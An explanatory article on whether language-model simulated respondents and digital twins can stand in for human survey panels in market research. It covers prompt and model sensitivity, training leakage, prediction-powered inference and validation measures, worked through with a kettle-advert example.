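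Taking the majority answer across all 32 versions did work, as each set then won 50 per cent of the time with both models. A separate test suggested that GPT-4's judgements also became more accurate. The least biased single prompt was different for the two models, so a firm can't find one neutral prompt and use it with every model. Brucks and Toubia recommend at least balancing order and labels. The kettle maker can do this at no extra cost by spreading its 400 calls over the 32 layouts. Running all 400 in every layout would cost about $461 with Claude Fable 5.2, not much less than the $571 for real people.

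This experiment used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and no personas. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, tested 13 small open models on two personality questionnaires with five different personas. They rewrote the persona, the instruction, the question and the answer symbols in five ways each, without changing the meaning. In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols affected the answers more than rewording the persona or the question did. For a substantial share of the questions, these rewrites affected the answers more than switching to a different persona did. In such a model, answers could differ less between simulated students and pensioners than between two ways of numbering the scale. Larger models may be more stable, but the study did not include any.

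Sometimes nobody can explain why a particular wording matters. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's preference between two cities, names or numbers can appear or disappear depending on how the question is worded. One of the occasional outliers among the wordings was the bland request "Please identify your preferred option among these two cities/names/numbers."

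*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that in Google's Gemma 4, whether a document sounded authoritative or recent had about four times as much influence on the answer as its position. The test used documents in a prompt, not survey options. Still, putting a polished product slide beside a customer's offhand remarks could lead a model to give the slide too much weight.

### Hundreds of defensible set-ups

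A researcher must also choose a model, a temperature, the amount of detail in the persona, and whether to ask the questions together or one at a time. Jamie Cummins tried 252 combinations of these choices in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*. The human data came from 85 people who answered questionnaires on whether the world is just and on their gut feelings about African-Americans and European-Americans.

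The correlation between the two scores was 0.26 among people, but among the simulated participants it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, depending on the set-up. One version with GPT-3.5 gave 0.24 at a temperature of 1, almost the same as among people, but 0.17 at a temperature of 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Randomness in the answers doesn't explain the range, because the range was just as wide among set-ups with a temperature of zero.

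The small human sample makes some of these errors look worse than they are. When Cummins used one random half of the people to predict the correlation in the other half, the typical error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for a simulation. The average set-up was therefore about as good as a survey of 42 people, which is too few to estimate a correlation well.

The greater danger is that researchers can choose which results to report. In 99.7 per cent of the random splits, at least one set-up matched the second half of the human participants more closely than the first half did. A researcher who tried all 252 set-ups and reported the best could nearly always claim that it matched people better than a human sample does.

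Published results can also change with the set-up. Cummins reran the third study from Argyle and colleagues' paper, which tested whether a silicon sample reproduced the links between Americans' political views, habits and backgrounds. The original GPT-3 answers had a correlation of 0.72 with the human pattern. Of 66 alternative set-ups, 53 gave usable results, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.84. Some of the others failed because the models refused to guess a person's age, gender or race. The set-up that did best here had been well below average in the test on 85 people.

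Suppose the kettle maker's two headlines are equally good, and each set-up has a one-in-four chance of showing a significant win for the savings headline. The false alarms in the marketing replications imply roughly that rate, if they favour each headline equally often. A manager who likes the savings headline and tries ten independent set-ups has a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one that shows such a win. The true chance is somewhat lower because real set-ups are not fully independent. This can happen without dishonesty, since each change to the prompt may look like an improvement when she makes it.

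Cummins recommends that researchers write down the purpose of the simulation, the human benchmark and the measure of success before they start. They should also publish the results of every reasonable set-up, not just the one they chose. If they want to use the best set-up, they should pick it on one half of the human data and test it on the other.

That last step needs a reasonably large sample. On half of the 85 people, the best set-up gave a correlation of 0.169, compared with 0.165 for the people themselves. On the other half, it gave −0.02, compared with 0.357 for the people. With the 500 people in the political data, the best set-up's match with the human pattern fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

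### When the model changes

A firm can use the same prompt and still get different answers when it changes models. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked two OpenAI models to forecast the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecast and actual effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.89 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts.

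Newer models are not always less biased. GPT-4 preferred the first option more strongly than the older GPT-3, which chose it 53 per cent of the time. GPT-4 also preferred the letter B more strongly, though its preference for the symbol % was much weaker. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) cites work by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated survey answers also changed with the wording and the model.

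The simplest protection against model changes is to request a dated version, as Brucks and Toubia did with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, though this works only until the provider retires it. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, stay the same for as long as the firm keeps a copy. Kinzinger and Hartmann chose such models for their German twins partly so that others could reproduce the work exactly. A firm that relies on a provider can rerun a fixed set of old questions every month and check whether the averages have moved by more than they normally do between runs.

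### Training for helpfulness

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then post-train it to follow instructions, reason correctly and behave as a useful assistant. Survey respondents are often neither correct nor helpful, so post-training could make a model worse at simulating them.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well language models predict people's behaviour using Psych-201, a collection of 25.9 million responses by 208,021 people in psychology experiments. They gave each model the transcript of a person's session and measured how much probability it assigned to what the person did next. In one session, the participant had to press E if a word existed and R if it didn't, and wrongly pressed R for "seaplane". A good model of people has to assign some probability to such mistakes.

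Post-trained models predicted people less well than their base models did in almost every comparison, across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. On average, models trained to follow instructions did worse by 0.11 standard deviations and models trained to reason by 0.14, both small differences by the usual convention. The gap was largest in tasks on language and reasoning. People often reason with rules of thumb, whereas post-training rewards correct answers. This may help explain why Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were hyper-rational, one of the five distortions they listed.

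Post-trained models also give less varied answers, but Binz and colleagues found that this alone didn't explain the result. Adding facts about the participant, such as age, education and nationality, hardly changed the accuracy of the predictions, so a more detailed persona is unlikely to fix the problem.

Further training on human data did help. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's choices in an earlier version of the collection, predicted responses in new tasks better by 0.28 standard deviations on average. A firm could also use an open base model and write its survey as a transcript for the model to continue, much as Argyle and colleagues did with GPT-3. But the study used laboratory tasks and had no access to the base versions of models like Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra, so it can't show how much post-training harms the panels that firms buy.

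### Do newer models simulate people better?

The best evidence that the answers change with the prompt, the model and the training data comes from forecasting. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the plans researchers had registered before running economics experiments and asked the models to predict the size of each effect. Every model got the same 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026.

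| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

GPT-5.1 reduced the error of the simple average by 14 per cent and GPT-6 Astra by 39 per cent. The differences between the models after GPT-5.1 were small and not always statistically significant. Half of Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, but its average error was 0.098, which could still be too large to choose between two headlines whose effects differ by 0.1.

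Most of the evidence that newer models are no better at simulating people comes from studies in which the model plays a person. Cummins found no advantage for newer models in either of his tests, and Peng and colleagues got their best digital twins from GPT-4.1, ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the Psych-201 data, the gap between the base model and the instruction-trained one grew with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

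However, the Qwen base models kept improving. The most likely explanation is that newer models contain more knowledge about people, but their training as assistants makes that knowledge harder to draw out when they are asked to act as a particular shopper. Asking for a forecast avoids some of that difficulty. The kettle maker could run its simulated panel as usual and also ask the same model directly which headline will do better and by how much. Vivalt found that forecasts were more accurate when study plans were longer, so the firm should describe the audience, the advert and the outcome in full. It should also ask for a range, because Astra and the other models tended to give wider ranges for effects that were harder to predict.

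That explanation is still a guess. Economics experiments differ from advert tests in many ways, and a fair comparison would use both methods on the same adverts.

### Has the model already read the study?

Training leakage means that a study's materials or results were in the text a model learned from. A simulated panel can then reproduce the published finding from that text without simulating how people respond. Its accuracy on that study is weak evidence of how well it will do on a new advert that nobody has written about. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing language models with people, and only one of those studies included a comparison on new scenarios.

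Yeykelis and colleagues had good reason to worry about leakage, because the newest of the marketing papers they used appeared in May 2024 and their version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from June 2024. They first asked the model whether it knew the papers, and its answer was no.

They then ran a multiple-choice test called DE-COP on five of the 14 papers. Each question offered one exact extract from the paper and three paraphrases with small changes, such as "brunch" for "dinner". A model trained on the paper should pick the exact extract more than 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Ten simulated participants answered each question. For four papers, all ten chose the same wrong passage. For the fifth, three chose the right passage and seven chose the same wrong one.

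This is mildly reassuring, but the test was small. Ten identical answers from one model amount to little more than one guess, so the result rests on about five guesses. The test also left nine of the 14 papers unchecked. If three of the 14 were in the training data, a random choice of five had a 23 per cent chance of missing all three. A model can also reproduce a finding without being able to identify the paper's exact words. "People prefer products developed with a university" is a single sentence that could have reached the training data through an abstract or a news story. Running the same test on a famous older paper, which the training data almost certainly contained, would show whether the method can detect leakage in this model.

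A language model's denial that it has seen a paper is weak evidence, because the model has no list of its training documents to check and generates its answer in the same way as any other text. Models can also be wrong about their own behavior. When Brucks and Toubia asked GPT about their task, it replied, "The order or labels of the sets will not influence my answer," which was false.

A model's claims to remember a paper are unreliable too. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 reported recalling 14 of 180 papers. When asked for the size of the main effect, it did not come within 0.2 standard deviations for any of the 14. That suggests it had not memorised exact results, but a simulated panel can look accurate even if the model only vaguely remembers which advert won.

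Asking a model whether it remembers a study's results can still be useful as a warning. The models in Vivalt's study reported remembering some results from papers that she had already excluded because their findings were public. A firm should drop a study if the model gives a positive answer, but it shouldn't take a negative answer as proof that the results were absent from the training data.

### Results that came after the training

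A stronger safeguard is to test the model on studies that people completed after its training cut-off, because those results can't be in its training data. Researchers can also use unpublished results, such as a company's own advert tests.

Choosing studies whose findings a model could not have seen in training takes care, because researchers often present findings long before they publish them. Vivalt began with 100 candidate records and kept 39 papers, leaving out those whose findings had become public too early. She switched off web search and closely checked papers the models had predicted almost perfectly, since a study's plan might, for instance, include results from a pilot. She also repeated the analysis, leaving out each paper in turn.

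The largest test of simulated participants on unseen studies found no drop in accuracy. Hewitt and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.90 for the unpublished survey experiments, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data, and 0.85 for all the experiments. The gap is probably due to chance or to differences between the sets of studies, since there is no reason to expect a model to do better on results it has never seen.

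TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* describes another test whose result leakage can't explain, because GPT-4 predicted the pattern of people's scores months before anyone had answered the questions. GPT-4 had also invented the personality traits being tested, using material such as a Bosch oven manual.

Digital twins reacted differently to preselected options in a published design and a new one, which suggests that leakage may matter more for famous experiments. But this is only one pair of experiments, and they may have differed in other ways. A kettle maker that tests its panel on a textbook pricing trick should expect the panel to look more accurate than it would on a new experiment.

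A drop in accuracy on recent studies wouldn't prove leakage either. Prices rise, brands fall out of favour and new products appear, so a model's information about consumers goes out of date after its training ends. To separate the two causes, a researcher could compare published and unpublished studies from the same period before the training cut-off. The model's market information would be equally current for both, but its training data could include only the published results.

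Clean tests also don't stay clean, because each new model has a later training cut-off and its training text may include studies that were unpublished when earlier models were trained. Vivalt could use all 36 papers in her main sample to test GPT-5.1 but only 21 to test GPT-6 Astra. A firm's private results stay usable for longer, unless the firm sends them to a provider that may train on them.

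## How can a small human sample correct simulated answers?

The kettle maker can vary its prompts and stay with one dated model, but its simulated panel may still be wrong, and adding more simulated customers won't help. Random error, which comes from the luck of who happens to answer, shrinks as the number of answers grows. Bias is the gap that would remain with an unlimited number of answers. The two combine as follows:

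$$\text{typical error} = \sqrt{\text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance of the answers}}{\text{number of answers}}}$$

In the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, the digital twins' mean answer differed from the human mean by an average of 0.352 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. In the table, the bias is set to 0.352, and simulated answers are assumed to vary as much as people's.

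| Number of answers | Typical error, people | Typical error, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

A firm would get more accurate averages by asking 100 people than by running a million simulated twins. The twins' averages were closer on some questions, but a firm can't tell which without asking people.

Pooling real and simulated answers doesn't solve the problem either. *Large Language Models for Market Research* added increasing numbers of simulated responses to 50 real ones from a survey about COVID-19 vaccines. The error did not shrink, and with most models it grew, because the simulated responses increasingly outnumbered the real ones.

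### When simulated answers could stand alone

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) sets out conditions under which researchers can rely on a model's output without knowing how the model works. Hullman and colleagues apply two of these conditions to simulated participants.

One condition is that there is no training leakage, which the previous section covered. A firm can sometimes do without this condition by listing every case it cares about and testing a random selection on people. If the kettle maker has 500 possible headlines and tests 50 chosen at random, the model's accuracy on the 50 is a fair estimate of its accuracy on all 500, even if it has memorised some of them.

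The other condition is that the model's errors are unrelated to whatever the researcher is studying. In an advert test, this means that the errors must be the same for both adverts. Suppose that people and simulated customers give these average ratings:

| | "Boils in 90 seconds" | "Cuts £30 a year" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Simulated customers | 2.9 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
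| Error | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |

The simulation doubles the effect of the savings headline, even though its average for each headline is off by only a tenth of a point and the errors cancel out across the whole sample. A panel that rated both headlines a full point too high would get the effect exactly right, because subtracting one average from the other removes the shared error.

Accurate labels from a model don't guarantee a good estimate. Hullman and colleagues cite a test by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90 per cent accurate. A regression using those labels gave an estimate that was off by roughly 30 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

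Ludwig and colleagues show that errors in a model's labels can change a study's conclusions. They had five OpenAI models label news headlines as good, bad or neutral for the company concerned, using nine prompts per model, and related the labels to later share returns. The estimated relationship changed in size, and sometimes in direction, with the model and prompt. They also prove that only perfectly accurate labels rule out errors in such estimates for every question a researcher might ask.

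To check the second condition for a new pair of headlines, the kettle maker would have to show both to people. Since it needs some human answers anyway, it could combine them with the simulated ones, the alternative that *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) recommends.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method introduced by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023, combines a small set of real observations with many model predictions. It uses the real observations to remove the model's average error. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) adapted the method to studies that combine people with simulated participants.

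To estimate the average purchase intent for one kettle, the firm would:

1. ask 200 randomly chosen customers how likely they are to buy it;
2. write a persona for each of the 200 and have the model answer the same question as that person;
3. write personas for many other customers from the same population, say 20,000, and have the model answer for them too;
4. combine the three averages.

The estimate is

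$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y}_n + \lambda\,(\bar{S}_N - \bar{S}_n).$$

$\bar{Y}_n$ is the average answer of the $n = 200$ people, $\bar{S}_n$ is the average simulated answer for the same people, and $\bar{S}_N$ is the average simulated answer for the $N = 20{,}000$ others. The weight $\lambda$ (lambda) controls how much the simulation counts. The firm uses only the human average when $\lambda$ is 0 and gives the simulated answers full weight when it is 1.

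The term in brackets measures how unusual the 200 people are, according to the model. Suppose that the 200 people's answers average 3.40, the simulated answers for the same people average 3.90, and those for the other 20,000 average 3.96. The simulated answers are half a point too high, but this bias raises both simulated averages, so it cancels when the firm subtracts one from the other. The remaining difference of 0.06 suggests that the firm happened to recruit customers who are slightly less keen than usual, so the estimate should be a little above 3.40.

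How far above depends on the weight. With very many simulated answers, the weight that gives the most precise estimate is

$$\lambda = r \times \frac{\text{standard deviation of human answers}}{\text{standard deviation of simulated answers}},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between each person's answer and the simulated answer for that person. If $r$ is 0.5, people's answers have a standard deviation of 1 and simulated answers one of 0.6, the best weight is 0.83, and the estimate is 3.40 + 0.83 × 0.06 = 3.45.

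| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people | 3.40 | 3.26 to 3.54 |
| 20,000 simulated customers | 3.96 | 3.95 to 3.97 |
| People and simulation combined | 3.45 | 3.33 to 3.57 |

The simulated answers alone give the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong value. Combining them with the human sample gives an interval about 13 per cent narrower than the human sample alone, and it is still centred on what people would say. To compare two advert headlines, the firm can calculate the combined estimate for each and subtract one from the other.

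The method doesn't require the model to be accurate, but the 200 people and the 20,000 personas must come from the same population, or the firm must reweight them to match. The model must not have trained on the 200 people's answers, so a firm that fine-tunes a model on some respondents needs different respondents for the correction. The samples must be reasonably large, since the guarantees hold only approximately for small ones.

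The correction also depends on the quality of the human data. If the 200 people came from a panel where chatbots fill in many of the surveys, the corrected results would reflect the chatbots' answers.

Correction also reduces the risk that a manager will keep changing the set-up until the panel produces the answer she wants. Ludwig and colleagues point out that corrected results from different prompts and models all estimate the same human quantity. A poor prompt makes the estimate less precise but not systematically wrong.

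### How many people the simulated answers are worth

The effective sample size is the number of people who would give the same precision without any simulation. The variance formulas in the study by Wang and colleagues of digital twins as statistical substitutes give

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \dfrac{r^2}{1 + n/N}},$$

which becomes $n/(1 - r^2)$ when $N$ is very large. Because the correlation is squared, a weak one adds very little.

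| Correlation between a person's answer and the simulated one | 200 people count as |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 202 |
| 0.2 | 208 |
| 0.3 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 392 |

The twins' answers in the 19 studies had an average correlation of 0.197 with the human answers, so they would have made a sample of 200 people about as precise as a sample of 208.

Even a twin that knew people's stable views exactly would make an estimate from 200 people only as precise as one from about 515, because those views accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in the Twin-2K-500 answers.

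A model's ability to predict averages doesn't matter here. Suppose the model gave the correct average for the kettle but assigned its 20,000 answers to customers at random. Then $r$ would be zero, and the simulated answers would not affect the estimate. The method does not assume that the simulated average is right, so it uses the simulated answers only to adjust for which customers happened to take part.

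The same applies to advert tests. GPT-4 was good at predicting the sizes of effects across many experiments, which is useful for choosing which headlines to test. But correcting a single headline test requires simulated answers to correlate with human answers among individuals who saw the same headline, and a model that predicts effect sizes well can be nearly useless for this.

Van Loon and Kanopka, in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, propose treating predictions as extra measurements within a randomised experiment. In their method, the model can also answer for the same persona under both headlines, in separate calls. The two simulated answers are usually positively correlated, so their difference is less noisy than a comparison between two separate groups of personas.

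Their software guide, *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), gives an example with a budget of $5,000, where a person costs $5 and a prediction 1 cent. The money would pay for 1,000 people, or for 970 people and 15,000 predictions, two for each of 7,500 personas. On the guide's figures, the second design is as precise as a study of about 1,900 people. But van Loon and Kanopka invented the data, and the correlations they built in were about 0.64 for one advert and 0.77 for the other. With a correlation of 0.2, the second design would be worth at most about 1,010 people, hardly more than the first.

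### Gains in surveys and moral choices

Gains with real data have been modest. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 decisions predicted by a language model. According to Hullman and colleagues, this raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13 per cent. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.35. Adding the equivalent of one human decision took roughly 78 simulated ones.

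Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the method on three survey questions about what Americans had eaten in the past day, whether they were better off than their parents were at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. They simulated the answers in four ways with four small or inexpensive models, then corrected the results with answers from 100 people.

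Without correction, the four methods missed the true average by 35 to 86 per cent. A baseline that reused the previous day's food diary or picked survey answers at random missed by only 24 per cent. After correction with a tuned weight, the error fell to 3 to 5 per cent. The effective sample size rose by 1 to 7 per cent on average, and by 14 per cent in the best case, where the personas included people's earlier food diaries.

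The 100 people account for most of the fall in error. The tuned weights on the simulated answers averaged only 0.05, 0.15 and 0.3 on the three questions, so the estimates relied mainly on the human answers. Giving the simulated answers full weight reduced the effective sample size by 32 to 43 per cent, equivalent to discarding that share of the human data. A firm should therefore never fix the weight at 1 without checking.

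Krsteski and colleagues also asked whether human answers are more useful for fine-tuning a model or for correcting its answers. With 1,000 human answers about diet, error was lowest when they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using more for fine-tuning improved precision but increased bias and made the results less certain. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites a more favourable result for fine-tuning from Huang and colleagues, who trained a model on how answers shift from one group to another and needed 53 to 69 per cent less real data.

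Correcting the overall average doesn't necessarily correct each group. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one overall correction to the diet data, the error fell for six of the seven groups they checked but rose from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent for women. The kettle maker would need enough older customers in its human sample to correct that group's simulated answers separately.

### Why conjoint studies gained more

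*Large Language Models for Market Research* reports much larger savings. In its vaccine survey, people chose between vaccines that differed in effectiveness, length of protection, side effects and who endorsed them. Combining people's choices with simulated ones gave the same accuracy with 24.9 to 79.8 per cent less survey data, depending on the model and the prompt. The same reductions would save $107 to $342 on a kettle study that surveyed 300 people for about $429. The method also beat the alternatives in a second test, on sports cars.

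It works by learning how to convert simulated choices into human ones. Suppose 200 people and their simulated counterparts each decide whether to buy a kettle:

| Simulated customer's decision | Number of pairs | People who bought |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | 120 | 60 (50%) |
| Don't buy | 80 | 20 (25%) |

In the simulation, 60 per cent would buy, but only 40 per cent of people did. The table also gives a rule for converting simulated answers. A simulated "buy" means a 50 per cent chance that a person buys, and a simulated "don't buy" means a 25 per cent chance. If 70 per cent of simulated customers would buy a new kettle with temperature control, the estimate for people is 42.5 per cent (0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 25). In the real method, the conversion also depends on the product's features, and an analyst then fits the usual conjoint model to the converted choices.

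This explains much of the gain. A survey about one kettle can't correct the simulated average for another. In a conjoint study, people's choices between some products help correct the simulated choices between others, because all the products are combinations of the same few features. The paper also argues that the gap between model and people is easier to learn from a small sample than people's preferences are. A model's simulated choices may already favor vaccines that work and last, as buyers' choices do, so the human data is needed only to estimate the remaining difference.

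Product features also influence conjoint choices in ways that a model can predict, whereas answers to an ordinary survey question vary mostly because people differ. To estimate a simple average, prediction-powered inference would need a correlation of 0.5 between simulated and human answers to save 25 per cent of the human sample, and 0.89 to save 80 per cent. No twin described so far comes close to 0.89 on ordinary questions.

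The larger savings depend on the stronger assumption that the conversion rule has the right form. Prediction-powered inference needs no such rule. In the paper's comparison, the two methods did about equally well with few product features, and the conversion method did better with many. But the rule could fail where simulated answers reflect a misreading of the question. If they treat a higher kettle price as a sign of a smarter shop, a rule learned at £30 and £40 may not hold at £60. The vaccines were also one of the most discussed products in history, so a model's training data probably contained more about them than about a folding kettle.

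### Can twins make up for missing participants?

Digital twins need a better test than whether their averages look human, according to Wang and colleagues. They introduce the idea of statistical substitutability, which is the extent to which twins can reduce the number of people a study needs without making its conclusions invalid. They assess it on four criteria:

- whether the twins reproduce the average human result;
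- whether they predict which people will answer above or below the average for their group;
- whether that information is enough to make up for missing people in a sample of realistic size;
- whether a correction learned in one population still works in another.

The first two criteria often gave conflicting results. Among the 12 studies that Wang and colleagues reconstructed, one of the closest matches in average effect came from a study of how the framing of a choice changes people's decisions. The effect size was 0.76 for people and 0.94 for twins. But the correlation between people and their twins within each condition was 0.003, so using the twins would not have reduced the number of people the study needed. The highest correlation, 0.260, came from a study where the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction.

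For the third criterion, Wang and colleagues tested whether twins could make up the shortfall when a study recruited only 90 per cent of its planned participants. The squared correlation must exceed the share of the sample being replaced, so replacing 10 per cent requires a correlation of about 0.32 and replacing half requires 0.71. None of the 12 studies reached 0.32, and in 500 random draws per study at the original sample sizes, the twins never made up the shortfall. In a much smaller study, with 114 of 128 planned participants, they sometimes succeeded, but in at most 18 per cent of draws.

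In Wang and colleagues' political study, Democrats and Republicans estimated how negatively the other party viewed them, and each side thought the other was about twice as negative as it really was. Of the six models tested, GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation with the human answers, 0.222. Adding the twins reduced variance by at most 6.9 per cent, and that required a weight calculated from the full human data. With the right weight, adding twins can't make a result less precise than human answers alone, but a firm with few human answers has to estimate that weight. When the researchers estimated it from a smaller sample, adding the twins often made the result less precise.

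The political study also tested the fourth criterion, since the researchers learned the correction from the original participants and applied it to the Twin-2K-500 twins. With 115 human answers, the average gap between GPT-4.1-mini's results and the original human ones fell from 46.6 to 7.3 points. For Llama 4 Scout, the gap stayed near 30 however many human answers the researchers used. Nobody knows whether the corrected results are right for the people behind the twins, because those people never answered these questions. Similarly, a kettle maker that learned a correction from British customers and applied it in Kenya would not know whether the results were right for Kenyan customers.

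Qwen3.8's averages were closest to people's, but another model had the highest correlation. Because the human sample will correct the average, a firm choosing a model for this purpose should choose by correlation.

### Is the human sample enough by itself?

Hullman and colleagues object that once a researcher has enough human data to measure a model's bias reliably, she may have enough to answer her question without the model. If the simulation adds the equivalent of eight people to a sample of 200, she could instead recruit eight more people, which costs about $11 on Prolific and needs no special statistics.

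Ludwig and colleagues reply that simulated answers can supplement human data instead of replacing it. If they make an estimate more precise, the researcher gains that precision at very little cost. Hullman and colleagues accept that this could matter in fields such as health, where the stakes are high and budgets are tight.

Whether adding simulated answers is cheaper than recruiting more people depends on the price of an interview and the correlation between simulated and human answers. If a firm generates one simulated answer to match each person interviewed and ten more besides, using Claude Fable 5.2 at 3.6 cents an answer, simulation is cheaper when an interview costs more than about $1.35 at a correlation of 0.5, or about $10.50 at a correlation of 0.2. A cheaper model such as Claude Haiku 4.5 lowers these thresholds to about 17 cents and $1.31, if its answers correlate equally well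 with people's.

Study size does not affect this calculation, because a larger human sample needs proportionally more simulated answers. The objection is therefore mostly right for ordinary kettle buyers at $1.43 each. Even with the cheapest model, a correlation of 0.2 would save the firm about a dollar on a sample of 200.

Simulation saves more when participants are expensive to interview. If interviews with senior managers cost about $18 each and simulated answers had a correlation of 0.5 with real ones, 200 interviews combined with simulations would be about as precise as 259 interviews alone. The extra 59 interviews would cost roughly $1,050, while the simulations would cost $79. This assumes the model simulates managers as well as it simulates ordinary buyers, which is doubtful.

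A firm can't easily know the correlation between simulated and human answers in advance. Van Loon and Kanopka's guide suggests running a pilot, and its example uses 100 people. If that pilot gave a correlation of 0.2, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.38, so the simulation could add nothing or make 100 people count as 117. Old surveys are a better source, because a firm that has kept a few thousand customers' answers and basic details can simulate those customers and measure the correlation, paying only for the model calls.

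## What tests should a simulated panel pass before it is trusted?

If a simulated panel overrates a headline, the kettle maker runs one unnecessary test if it checks the result with human participants, but wastes a campaign if it skips that check. A panel therefore has to meet a much higher standard to replace a human test than to choose what goes into one.

### Screening ideas or replacing the human test

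Hullman and colleagues describe a workflow for each use. In simulate-then-validate, a firm simulates responses to many headlines and tests the most promising ones on people. In validate-then-simulate, it compares the simulated panel with people on some adverts and, if the results agree, relies on the panel alone for others.

The same panel gives very different results in the two workflows. The table uses the earlier example of 100 headlines, 20 of which are better than the current one. It assumes that the panel makes mistakes as often as the one in the marketing replications, that human tests have the usual error rates, and that the panel's mistakes are unrelated to those of the human tests.

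| Method | Better headlines chosen (of 20) | Others chosen (of 80) | Headlines tested on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel alone | 15 | 41 | 0 |
| Panel, then people | 12 | 2 | 56 |
| People alone | 16 | 4 | 100 |

If the firm uses the panel to screen headlines before testing them on people, it runs 44 fewer human tests but misses four of the better headlines that human tests alone would have found. If it relies on the panel alone, it gets 56 apparent winners, most of them no better than its current headline.

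A panel only has to beat a random draw to be of some use for screening. Fifty-six headlines picked at random would include about 11 of the better ones, and the panel's list includes 15. The firm should also include some rejected headlines in the human test, perhaps a random ten of the 44, to estimate how many good ones the panel rejects.

Screening works less well when the effects are small, as they often are in social science, because a slight bias in the model can produce many false leads. Hullman and colleagues cite a study by Manning and colleagues in which a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and both errors involved smaller effects. They also expect simulated rankings to be coarser than they look. A panel might separate the best ten headlines from the worst ten but put the best ten in the wrong order. If labs published how they used simulation along with the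 final human results, everyone could learn how coarse the rankings are.

After their soft-drink survey, Kaiser and colleagues recommended simulated answers only for early concept tests and decisions with lower stakes.

### What researchers check at present

Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on simulated participants, of which 52 reported empirical work and favoured the method. The table sorts these 52 by the most demanding check each one made.

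| Most demanding check | Papers | The same check for a kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Averages | 35 | Do people and the panel give the same average rating? |
| Spread or shape of the answers | 11 | Does the same share of each group answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5? |
| Individuals | 6 | Does each simulated customer answer like the real one? |

If the kettle maker attached every twin's answers to the wrong customer, the averages and the spread would not change, so most of the checks in the first 46 papers would give the same results. The six papers that matched individuals all reported an average error or a rate of agreement. None compared this with predicting the item mean for everyone, which can score well on such measures without using any information about the individual.

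The review makes the field look somewhat more careless than it is. Ahn and colleagues counted 16 critical papers separately, including the study of digital twins by Peng and colleagues. They also defined an individual check narrowly, so a paper that matched only one answer per person counted as checking averages. And a firm that wants only an average needs only that check, though it isn't enough if the firm then uses the same panel to decide which customers should see an advert.

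*Your Next Respondent Might Be an LLM* (Sarstedt, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 285 comparisons of simulated and human samples. The results were similar in 24.9 per cent of them, agreed partly in 9.8 per cent and diverged in 65.3 per cent. Models did better on stable traits such as personality and political preferences than on well-established effects in consumer behaviour. The review mixes many methods and its studies are older than the current models, so it is weak evidence of what a careful set-up could achieve today. But a firm that has tested nothing itself can reasonably start by assuming that simulated results will often differ from human ones.

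### What each measure can miss

| Measure | What a good score shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | Answers are close to people's | Whether the panel can tell people apart |
| Correlation of effects | Adverts with larger effects get larger predictions | Exaggerated effects and false alarms |
| Distribution similarity | The right share of the panel gives each answer | Whether the right people give them |
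| Correlation across people | The panel ranks people correctly | Ratings that are all too high or too low |

Suppose four headlines raise purchase intent by 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 points, and the panel predicts 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The correlation between the real and predicted effects is 1, yet the panel predicts an effect for a headline that has none and puts the others at four or five times their real size.

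The measures also give different results on real data. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely a given person was to choose each answer in the World Values Survey. Its combined predictions were close to the real distribution of answers, with a gap of 0.037 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). But the answer it rated most likely matched the person's actual answer only 28 per cent of the time.

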